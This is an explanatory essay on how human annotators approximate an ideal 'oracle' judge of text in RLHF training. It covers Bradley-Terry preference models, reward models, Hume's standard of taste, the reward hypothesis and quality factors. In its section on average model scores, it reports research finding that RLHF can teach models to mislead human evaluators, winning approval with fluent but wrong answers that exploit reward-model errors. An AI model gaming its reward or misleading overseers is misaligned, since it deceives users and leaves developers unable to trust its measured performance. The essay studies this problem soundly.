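# The ideal judge of text quality and how closely human annotators approximate it

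## How text is scored in training, and why people do the scoring

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across a vast collection of documents, which makes it fluent but gives it no particular tendency to answer questions well. To turn it into an assistant, they train it further, using some signal of which outputs are good. For most kinds of text, that signal comes directly or indirectly from annotators, who read and judge model outputs, usually for pay. Developers rely on these judgements because nobody has a correct score for every text.

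Such a score would have to rank texts like the two summaries in the following example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man writes that he is about to go on his first ever date, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle to the beach, but the weather is too poor for swimming. He is nervous and would like tips. This post is the prompt, meaning the text a model has to respond to. One model wrote that he is going to the beach on a date with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and what to do. Another wrote that he is going on his first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach, that he would like tips, and that he is a bit nervous and excited, and it ended the summary with "Thanks!"

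The first summary is shorter and keeps the practical question, but it omits that this is his first date, which is presumably why he is asking. The second keeps that fact and his nervousness, but uses one of its few words on a thank-you that no reader of a summary needs. Stiennon and colleagues judged summaries by how faithfully they convey the post to someone who can read only the summary. Even with this criterion, a person still has to decide whether leaving out the first date is worse than including the thank-you.

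The oracle score, written R\*, is the score an ideal judge would give after weighing every relevant factor with full information. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call it the oracular reward and concede that it may be neither accessible nor learnable. People disagree about what exactly it consists of. In practice, training uses the annotator score instead, which is the choice or rating that an actual person gives.

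### From a prompt to an updated model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way of using such judgements in training. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher numbers. In a video game, that number can be the game's score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues credit two groups, working independently in 2011, with the idea of inferring the goal from people's preferences instead (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Christiano, Leike and colleagues then made this work with large neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out the method that later chatbots followed, which they used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions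 with human feedback*, 2022).

Most of the training prompts came from customers who had typed them into a web interface for earlier OpenAI models, and annotators wrote the rest. For about 13,000 prompts, annotators also wrote good answers, which the language model learned to imitate. For a set of 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt from best to worst. The annotators were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had found through Upwork and Scale AI and selected with a screening test.

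Their rankings supplied the training data for a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number predicting how much annotators would like that output. The last step involves no people. The language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the answers close to the kind of text the reward model learned to score. The developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

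A reward model reduces how much people have to score. Christiano and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to train a system, far more than anyone could score, so they trained a reward model on human judgements of less than 1% of it. Some developers now use direct preference optimization, which still needs the comparisons but adjusts the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model.

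Annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Other annotators, who had contributed nothing to the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Both findings are based on annotator scores, so they show that the method gives annotators more of what they favour, but not whether an ideal judge would favour it too.

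### From choices to numbers

A ranking is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, developers need an assumption about how a person's choice depends on quality, and they usually take it from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as the common choice. With c for the prompt, o and o′ for two outputs, and R(c,o) for the score of an output, it reads:

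P(o preferred to o′) = σ(R(c,o) − R(c,o′)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the reward model gives the second beach summary 1.5 and the first 0.5, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that an annotator will choose the second summary about 73 times in 100. With a gap of 0, the prediction is 50 times in 100, and with a gap of 3, it is about 95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

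In training, developers start from the choices people made and adjust the reward model so that the formula gives those choices a high probability. If the annotator picked the second summary, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator picked the first, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the adjustment is much larger, narrowing the gap between the two summaries' scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats this process as inferring a hidden reward from noisy and varied preferences.

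The noise is considerable. At a gap of 1, two annotators who both follow the formula will agree on about 61% of pairs (0.73 squared plus 0.27 squared). The annotators who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which under the formula suggests gaps somewhat wider than 1.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every output for a given prompt therefore changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot show whether both summaries are good or both are bad. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that the winning answer in such data is often not correct and may just be the less incorrect of the two.

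The formula also understates human error. It assumes that annotators may waver when two outputs are close in score but almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues thought real people make mistakes at some constant rate however easy the question, so they built in a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. At a gap of 3, this lowers the predicted share of choices for the better output from 95% to about 91%. The adjustment doesn't account for annotators who are confidently wrong in the same direction. If most of them prefer a fluent falsehood to an awkward truth, the fitted reward model will give the falsehood the higher score.

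### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

Most developers ask annotators to compare outputs, but annotators could instead rate each output, say from 1 to 5. A rating can be used directly in a reinforcement learning algorithm and, unlike a comparison, records whether an output is good in absolute terms.

Ranking is attractive partly because it produces many comparisons. Rating N outputs gives N numbers, whereas ranking them gives N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is six pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. Some of these pairs are redundant, because someone who puts A above B and B above C has implied that A beats C. Nineteen well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort nine items. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they shuffled all the pairs together as if each were separate evidence. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely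 and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

The better argument for comparisons is that they take less effort. Chaudhari and colleagues reason that absolute scores demand more of annotators and are more likely to be inconsistent, because annotators have only the written guidelines to measure against, while in a comparison the other output serves as the baseline. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, add that single scores may fail to separate outputs of similar quality. An annotator who has just read ten dreadful summaries may well give the second beach summary a 6 out of 7, then a 5 the next morning, but this shift should have little effect on whether they think it is better than the first.

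These arguments rest mostly on plausibility. Christiano and colleagues did report that people found comparisons easier in some domains, and their contractors took three to five seconds over each one, but they were comparing video clips only one or two seconds long. Comparisons also lose information, because "slightly better" and "far better" both become a win. Lambert describes an early project that collected preferences on an eight-step scale, from strongly favouring one output to strongly favouring the other, and then reduced the answers to wins and losses before training the reward model. Neither a rating nor a ranking records what was wrong with the weaker output.

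### Why people do it

People score text in training because, for many purposes, nobody can write down what a good answer is. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a funny reply. There is no accepted procedure for measuring how funny a sentence is, so an algorithm has nothing to maximise. Annotators can provide a score because they can tell whether the reply makes them laugh.

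This reasoning assumes that people have a reasonably stable standard and that a number can represent it. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list the premises that RLHF inherited from older fields, including that human preferences exist and that all of them can be quantified. They cite behavioural economists who doubt that preferences exist, and they observe that preferences change with experience, whereas a reward function has to return the same value for the same text every time.

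Before RLHF, developers scored text with formulas, and they turned to people in large part because those formulas worked poorly. BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries, count the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference text. If the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal," then "The committee accepted the proposal" scores higher than "Members voted the plan down" because it shares four of the reference's five words instead of one, even though it reverses the meaning and the other sentence preserves it. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that such metrics don't account for paraphrase and variation in style, and often don't match people's perception of quality.

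Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE became less reliable as summaries improved. When it was used to pick the better of two summaries by models trained only on imitation, it agreed with annotators about 57% of the time. On summaries by their model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while their reward models agreed with annotators 62% of the time. They also optimized for ROUGE directly by generating many candidate summaries and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner than it did with a reward model, and at a much lower level.

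This evidence is circular because annotators supply both one of the methods being compared and the standard for comparing them. One test avoids this problem. The researchers took human-written summaries and swapped the roles of the people in them, which makes a summary false but just as readable, so they knew the right answer without asking anyone. The larger reward model, trained on annotators' choices, picked the true version 97.2% of the time. Annotators had evidently paid attention to meaning, at least with short posts about everyday life. To do that, they must have read the source and known enough to tell a paraphrase from a mistake. This takes a minute and no expertise with a Reddit post, but an annotator without legal training who is judging the summary of a tax ruling may have little to go on except how well it reads.

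People can also recognise things that they can neither define nor do. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, although they saw no clear way to write a reward for a backflip by hand. Kaufmann and colleagues argue more generally that feedback is much easier to give than a demonstration and does not require near-optimal skill, while a system that only imitates will struggle to outperform whoever it imitates. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, annotators preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length, so training on their choices had made the model better by their judgement than the writers it first learned from. The argument holds only if annotators can see the quality in the time they are paid for, as they can with a backflip.

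People also do the scoring because the text is written for people. If readers find an explanation confusing, then it is confusing, so for clarity, tone or humour, a human reaction is close to what developers want to measure. This is not the case for truth, because a reader may approve of a drug dose that is unsafe.

Even for tone, the argument works only if the annotator resembles the reader. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had not written the prompts and had to guess the users' intentions from the prompts alone. They describe the resulting model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers. The annotators' standards also depended partly on their instructions. OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user first when they judged outputs for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished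 models. The same person could therefore prefer one output under the first set of instructions and a different one under the second. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats the question of whose feedback goes into the model as the first problem with the method.

### Is judging easier than producing?

According to Lambert, a core intuition behind preference data is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Much of the case for using annotators depends on this intuition, which is true of some texts but misleading about others.

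A joke is easy to judge because doing so takes only as long as reading it, and the annotator's own amusement is most of the evidence. A short summary is also easy to judge because, as Stiennon and colleagues put it, one simply has to read the original to notice an inaccuracy. In an earlier project, though, annotators had approved of summaries that the researchers themselves thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room, and got annotators to agree with researchers on 77% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%. About a quarter of the comparisons remained in dispute, even though the texts were short, the criterion was stated and the annotators were closely supervised.

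An annotator who has time to check only five randomly chosen steps of a forty-step proof has a one-in-eight chance of checking the single false step, and must still recognize the error. Similarly, suppose two programs calculate a person's age from a date of birth, but one fails for people born on 29 February. Both run and look tidy, so an annotator who tests three ordinary birthdays will see no difference in the results and could sincerely prefer whichever program has better comments.

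Writing the proof may well be harder than checking it, so Lambert's intuition could hold here. But training also requires that the annotator be able to check the proof in the time available, and that may be too hard even if writing it is harder. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation grows more expensive as models reason at greater length and act over more steps, and that near or beyond expert level, evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the errors. The experiments that established RLHF give little guidance on this because they used clips of a second or two and summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

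### Human judgement in training in 2025 and 2026

The InstructGPT method is now one part of a longer process. Lambert divides current practice into imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output. For mathematics the program compares the final answer with a known solution, and for code it runs tests. These checks replace annotators on many of the tasks where annotators were weakest. Yang and colleagues note that creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated interactions with other software mostly lack such checks, since several different outcomes may be acceptable.

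On those tasks, people share the work with machine judges, which are language models that score the outputs of other models, largely because the machine judges are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement by a strong model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor might cost half a million dollars and deliver data in batches over six weeks, and the buyer will probably have to throw away some of the early batches.

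Leading laboratories still pay for human preferences and regard them as a competitive advantage. Outsiders don't know how much of the judgement used to train the latest models comes from people and how much from machines. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, most providers still depend heavily on RLHF with pairwise comparisons and disclose little about their methods. People also write the reference answers for many benchmarks. Some developers send the hardest comparisons to human annotators and the rest to a model.

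Human standards also increasingly enter training in reusable form. One example is a rubric, a written list of criteria, with points, that a machine judge can use to score any number of outputs. Yang and colleagues class rubrics, reward models and machine judges as human-grounded evaluation because, although no person looks at each new output, the criteria come from preferences, annotations or expert standards that people supplied. Each human judgement, right or wrong, therefore affects more outputs than it did in 2022. People still judge most of the texts that have no answer key or test, and nothing there would contradict a wrong judgement.

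## What the ideal judge is supposed to be

A judgement can be wrong only relative to a standard. For text in training, that standard is the oracle score R\*(c,o), a single number for each pair of prompt c and output o. The score depends on the prompt because the same text can answer one request well and another badly. A two-line summary of a Reddit post deserves a high score if the user asked for a summary, and a low one if the user asked the model to expand the post.

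Suppose a user asks for a birthday cake recipe for a child with a nut allergy, and the model returns a clear, appealing recipe that ends with a layer of marzipan, which contains almonds. An ideal judge would know this and would consider safety as well as flavour and clarity. It would give safety enough weight that good writing could not make up for an allergic reaction, and it would have enough time to read the whole ingredient list. It would also be consistent, giving the recipe the same score next week and never preferring recipe A to B, B to C, and C to A. People usually meet some of these requirements. For example, a pastry chef who knows what marzipan contains may still miss it when it is fourteenth in a list of twenty ingredients.

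### Whether an annotator can be wrong

Researchers who write R\* for this ideal define it differently, and their definitions give different verdicts on an annotator who misses the almonds.

Chaudhari and colleagues assume that the function already governs the feedback people give, so it can be inferred from that feedback. A rating is then the value of R\*, and a comparison shows which of two outputs has the higher value. If annotators overlook the almonds and rate the recipe highly, its R\* is high. Individual annotators may slip, since the Bradley–Terry formula allows some choices against the higher score, but they cannot all be wrong. This assumption suits a joke, whose quality is mostly a matter of whether people laugh, but it fits a recipe badly. Chaudhari and colleagues themselves regard one fixed number per text as a simplification, because it averages over different people and leaves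 out variation in each person's preferences.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines R\* as what developers truly want the model to achieve. Experts working without a time limit, often several together, typically establish it. For questions about long passages, Wen and colleagues used answers that three to five people had agreed on without a time limit. For programming problems, a program scored 1 if it passed every human-written test, an average of 34 per problem, and 0 otherwise. An annotator with only a few minutes can misjudge both answers and programs. This ideal is narrow, since a program that passes all its tests scores 1 even if nobody could maintain it. The experts are also only a means of finding out what developers want. A program with a bug that every test misses still scores 1, even though the developers did not want it.

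*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls the target a "deliberative reward", R\*, meaning the evaluation that the principal (whoever commissions the judgements) wants a person to apply after processing all the relevant information. An annotator who approved the marzipan recipe would presumably withdraw the approval on learning about the almonds, so the approval was a poor measurement of R\*. Full information is not enough, because the principal also chooses the criterion. If the developer asked only about safety and clarity, an annotator who knows all about the almonds but marks recipes down for using margarine also departs from R\*.

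Asking how closely annotators approximate the ideal judge is meaningful only if annotators can be wrong, as they can under the definitions of Wen and colleagues and of Xing. The choice of definition also affects where to look for errors. Chaudhari and colleagues assume, for their analysis, that the reward model matches R\* exactly on every text that annotators have judged. They still expect it to fail on other texts, because many different functions fit the same data and almost all of them are wrong elsewhere. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible texts just ten tokens long, so nearly all texts remain unjudged. More annotation would help reduce these errors. But if annotators can be wrong, the reward model also has errors on the texts they judged, and it will learn those errors more thoroughly from more judgements of the same kind.

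There are three different scores: the oracle score, the annotator score and the learned score, which is the reward model's prediction. Wen and colleagues' programming task has all three, though a simple rule replaces the reward model. The oracle score came from the full set of tests. The student annotators had ten minutes per program and, in a pilot study, wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. To imitate them cheaply in training, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. A program that fails only on very large numbers could earn that reward and satisfy the student but still have an oracle score of 0.

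Who may overrule an annotator depends on why the annotator's judgement counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Annotators may be extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and then the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. Annotators may instead be providing evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, and it would be irrational for designers to ignore that evidence merely because they expected something else. Or annotators may have the authority, like a jury or a small legislature, to settle a question without claiming to have found the correct answer.

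On the authority model, the annotators' decision sets the standard, so there is no R\* for them to discover. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative group and designers who have agreed to be bound by its decision. The 40 or so contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT were not such a group. The reason for consulting annotators also changes what their disagreement means. A split vote on whether marzipan contains nuts suggests that some of them are mistaken, but a split vote may be right when they represent a divided public.

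Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and deciding what role the annotators have in each. For the cake recipe, whether it contains nuts would be a matter of evidence, so people who know about ingredients would answer that question. Whether the model may recommend particular brands would be company policy, and annotators would extend the designers' view. A representative panel might decide how much the model should lecture parents about sugar. A single overall preference mixes these questions together, so nobody can tell which part of it is open to correction.

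### The average score of a model

Developers want to know whether a whole model has improved, which takes more than the score of one text. Chaudhari and colleagues define a model's performance as its average oracle score:

J(π) = E[R\*(c,o)]

Here π is the model, represented by the probabilities with which it produces each possible output, and E is the average over prompts c drawn from some collection and the outputs o that the model gives to them. J depends on the collection, so a model that is good at recipes and bad at contracts has a higher J on prompts from a cookery site than on prompts from a law office.

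Nobody can look up R\*, so developers replace it with the reward model's learned score R_φ, giving the estimate Ĵ(π) = E[R_φ(c,o)]. RLHF aims to raise J. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, developers can verify only that Ĵ has not fallen, and they may learn little about J from this if the reward model is inaccurate on the outputs in question. An invented example shows how J and Ĵ can diverge. A model has three ways of answering a prompt, and training changes how often it uses each.

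| Output | Oracle score | Learned score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but plain | 8 | 6 | 50% | 30% |
| Fluent but wrong | 2 | 9 | 20% | 60% |
| Clumsy and partly right | 4 | 3 | 30% | 10% |

The estimate rises from 5.7 to 7.5, while true performance falls from 5.6 to 4.0. A developer who saw only the learned scores would conclude that the model had improved. In general, the rise in Ĵ equals the rise in J plus the change in the reward model's average error. If that error stayed constant, it would cancel out in a comparison of the old and new models. But training makes the model more likely to produce texts that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates, so there is no reason to expect the error to stay constant.

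The gap between oracle and learned scores is the sum of two smaller gaps, one between the oracle and the annotators and one between the annotators and the reward model. Developers can estimate the second gap by hiring people to score the new model's outputs. Those scores don't measure the first gap, which can be large. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised human approval while barely improving correctness. To measure the whole gap, researchers need tasks with known answers, or an artificial setting in which a second reward model serves as the oracle.

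J also requires R\* to do more than rank outputs correctly. Suppose model A scores 4 and 4 on two prompts, and model B scores 7 and 0. A has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. Squaring every score keeps the ranking of outputs the same, but B now averages 24.5 and A averages 16. So the size of the gap between two scores has to be meaningful, and a gap of a given size has to mean the same thing for a cake recipe as for a contract.

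### Hume's true judges

Philosophers were defining quality by the verdict of a good judge long before reward models existed. David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) begins with two conflicting common-sense views. The first is that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so one person's pleasure in a poem seems as right as another's. The second is that putting the poet John Ogilby on a level with Milton seems as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife.

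Hume argued that beauty belongs to our feelings, but that certain qualities in a work are suited to producing those feelings, and some people detect them better than others. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume insists that their taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, although it would have been harder to prove. An annotator who notices a subtle flaw in an essay is in the same position when there is no reference answer to confirm it.

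Hume says a true judge has five qualities. Delicacy is the ability to notice small qualities in a mixture, and a critic without it responds only to the most obvious ones. Practice makes the critic's verdict clear and confident. Comparison with many other works teaches the critic how much praise each merit deserves, since people who have seen little admire trifles. The critic must also be free from prejudice and have the good sense to judge whether the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. Hume thinks any important work needs more than one reading, because the first is hurried and confused and some florid writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. His warning applies to annotators who read each output once and quickly.

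Full information can make it harder to judge whether a text is clear. Someone who knows everything about a drug is badly placed to say whether a leaflet about it is clear to patients, who know almost nothing about the drug. Hume's remarks on prejudice help with this difficulty. He held that a critic judging a speech from another age or nation must take up the situation of its intended audience. An ideal judge of the leaflet would need to know the pharmacology, to catch a wrong dose, and also be able to read as someone who doesn't know it.

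Hume held that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics, who he thought were rare. Wen and colleagues' panels of untimed experts are a modest version of the same arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes the standard objection that this is circular, since good art is whatever true critics endorse and we recognise true critics by their endorsing good art. Many recent interpreters think the five qualities break this circle but start a regress, because someone still has to judge whether a critic's responses are delicate enough. Hume replied that whether a person has good sense and is free of prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. This seems a fair answer for practice and time, which a developer can record, but it is weaker for delicacy, which is hard to test without texts whose qualities are already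 known. Choosing annotators because they agree with the developer's own ratings would make the standard circular again.

Even perfect critics might disagree. Hume allowed two blameless sources of difference, personal temperament and the customs of one's age and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people love concise writing while others love ornament. Hume thought it futile to look for a standard that could settle such preferences, though he was less tolerant of works that present vice without blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars nevertheless read Hume's critics as ideal figures who never disagree, while others take them to be real people with blameless biases.

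R\* can be a single function only if critics never disagree. Developers can partly solve this by treating the reader as part of the prompt, so that the same poem has one score for a twenty-year-old and another for a fifty-year-old. This works if the user has given some clue about who they are. When the prompt is just a request for a poem, qualified judges may score the same poem differently without any of them being wrong.

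### The reward hypothesis

A single judge might also be unable to put everything that matters on one scale. The assumption that it can is a form of reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. Chaudhari and colleagues appeal to this hypothesis when they assume that R\* exists, and note that others have challenged it.

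The hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is a fixed pattern of behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that one can then give +1 whenever the system does the desired thing and −1 otherwise. For text, this would require knowing the desired output for every prompt in advance, which would make a score unnecessary.

The hypothesis says more if a goal is a set of preferences between outcomes, including uncertain ones. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that it then holds exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. Four of them come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

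- Completeness: for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of C is added to both.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The remaining condition concerns how value builds up over time, so it matters less for a text that receives one score at the end. Preferences that meet the first four conditions determine the scores except for the zero point and unit size, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ, and this is enough to make the gaps in J meaningful.

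Completeness receives the most philosophical criticism. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that accepting it means denying that values such as happiness and justice can be incomparable. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin's argument that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure, so any single scale has to weight them arbitrarily or leave some out.

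Two outputs that seem incomparable may not be equally good, and improving one of them slightly tests whether they are. Suppose a user asks whether their late father's poems are any good, and one reply is candid and hurtful while another is kind and evasive. A judge who considers them equal should prefer the candid reply once someone has corrected a typo in it, because a small improvement breaks a tie. If the judge is as undecided as before, the replies were not equal. Many people would probably still be undecided, and giving each reply a single score cannot represent their judgment.

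Other critics object to adding up the factors. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that a weighted sum lets a high enough usefulness score offset a severe safety violation. If flavour, clarity and safety count equally, a marzipan recipe with scores of 10, 10 and 1 beats a plain safe one with 6, 5 and 9. This is a good argument against weighted sums, but R\* does not have to be a weighted sum. It could be a function that gives the lowest score to any recipe with nuts in it, regardless of flavour.

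Some people want a stricter rule, under which safety always comes first and flavour only breaks ties. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that no single number can represent such a lexicographic ordering. That claim is too strong for individual texts, because there are finitely many texts of limited length, and any finite list can be numbered from worst to best. The problem arises when scores are averaged. If a dull safe recipe scores 0, an excellent safe one 1 and a dangerous one −1,000, a model that writes 1,999 excellent recipes and one dangerous one averages about 0.5 and so beats a model that is always safe and dull. A larger penalty only raises the number of excellent recipes needed to outweigh a dangerous one. Defenders of a single scale can reply that people accept a small risk of serious harm for a good meal whenever they drive to a restaurant. The disagreement is then about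 whether some small enough risk is acceptable, as the continuity condition implies.

Limits on an average cause a different problem. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes that having many goals does not defeat the hypothesis, but argues that goals with a minimum threshold do. Bowling and colleagues give a formal example that carries over to text. A developer wants the most useful model whose rate of harmful answers is at most 1%. Model A is very useful but harmful 2% of the time, so the developer prefers model B, which is less useful but harmless. Now suppose that A or B answers only half of all prompts, and a dull, harmless model C answers the rest. The mixture with A is harmful 1% of the time, which is allowed, and it is more useful than the mixture with B. The developer therefore prefers the mixture with A, and this reversal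 violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues accept that a vector of several scores can express goals that a single score cannot, but say that those extra goals violate at least one of the conditions. In their view, this settles what the hypothesis requires but does not show it to be simply true or false. They answer the objection that people are irrational by distinguishing between stating a goal and pursuing it well. An annotator who contradicts their own ranking has not shown that a consistent ranking is impossible. Abel and colleagues likewise advise researchers to keep using rewards while remembering what a reward cannot express.

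Another reply is that in practice a model has to output something, but having to choose does not show that one option is better. Someone who must answer the question about the father's poems will send one of the two replies, and may have no view about which is best. Developers can keep a set of outputs that no other output beats in every respect and leave them unranked, which *The Specification Trap* calls a real improvement on a single score. It also notes that principles written in words have the same difficulty, since someone still has to decide which principle takes priority in each case.

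Annotators who find two replies incomparable must still choose between them if the form has no "cannot compare" option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a perfectly rational person forced to make such a choice can look irrational to a system learning from it, because the person may pick at random and choose differently next time. The paper proposes that systems should learn from incomplete preferences, and that some instructions, such as an order to shut down, should take absolute priority. Ordinary preference data does not distinguish reversals caused by incomparable replies from those caused by inattention. Only the inattentive annotator has failed to match an oracle score, because incomparable replies have no correct ranking.

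## Which factors count, and how much weight annotators give them

Most pairs of answers are easier to compare than the two replies about a late father's poems, but each answer is still usually better in some respects. If one is more accurate and the other is clearer, the choice depends on how much weight accuracy should get relative to clarity. An annotator can therefore differ from an ideal judge by misjudging how accurate or clear an answer is, or by judging both correctly but giving them the wrong weights.

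### Dividing quality into factors

Researchers have no standard list of quality factors, and many of the existing lists fit only one task. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, wanted one that would fit any task. They began with the reasons that crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs online) and experts had given for their ratings in earlier research, and removed the most subjective ones, such as ease of understanding. They also drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which a good speaker is truthful and says no more than necessary, and on what matters to users of commercial chatbots. This gave them ten types of error:

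- Harmfulness: the answer is unsafe or likely to offend.
- Fluency: it contains grammatical or spelling mistakes.
- Scope: it acts as if the chatbot were a person, or offers to do things a chatbot cannot do, such as make a phone call.
- Repetition: it repeats itself.
- Refusal: it declines a reasonable request.
- Formatting: it ignores the format or length that the user asked for.
- Relevance: it goes off topic.
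- Factuality: it is factually wrong, whatever the request said.
- Inconsistency: it misrepresents information in the request.
- Contradiction: it contradicts itself.

Some of the ten types are easy to confuse. If a news article says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a summary that repeats this is consistent with the request but factually wrong, while a summary that changes Rome to Paris without saying so is factually right but inconsistent. The ten types are only minimum requirements, so a dull answer with no insight or humour can meet them all.

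### Combining the factors

The simplest way to get from factors to a single score is a weighted sum. Each factor gets a score x and a weight w, and the overall score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose two judges are comparing answers A and B. One cares mostly about accuracy, and the other cares more about how an answer reads.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
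| Answer A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Weights of the accuracy-minded judge | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weights of the style-minded judge | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The accuracy-minded judge prefers B, by 0.76 to 0.65, while the style-minded judge prefers A, by 0.825 to 0.645. They agree on how accurate, complete, clear and pleasant both answers are, so a fact-check of answer A would not change the style-minded judge's preference. The accuracy-minded judge would switch to A if the weight on accuracy fell below about 0.36 and the other three weights stayed in the same proportions.

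The right weights depend on the prompt. A judge who weights style heavily would be badly wrong on a question about a drug dose, but may be about right on a message of condolence. An ideal judge would adjust the weights to each request. Some factors might not combine by simple addition at all, since a single dangerous ingredient ruins a recipe regardless of its other qualities.

Researchers use weighted sums because they can estimate the weights from people's ratings, but annotators don't do this arithmetic in their heads, so a weighted sum is at best an approximation of how they judge. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested reward models, which normally learn only which answer won, by also giving them each answer's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models'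 ability to tell preferred answers from rejected ones rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each factor had only a weak effect by itself, and the combinations mattered more, which a simple weighted sum would miss.

A choice also doesn't show whether the annotator's weights or perceptions were at fault. An annotator who picks answer A may give little weight to accuracy. But an annotator who gives accuracy a lot of weight and mistakenly rates A's accuracy at 0.7 would give A an overall score of 0.80 and pick it too.

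### Which errors lowered annotators' scores

To find out which errors influence an overall score, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 outputs. Most came from four language models, and the rest were human-written reference texts. The prompts asked for product descriptions, instructions for everyday tasks or summaries of news articles. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for the ten types of error. A separate group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

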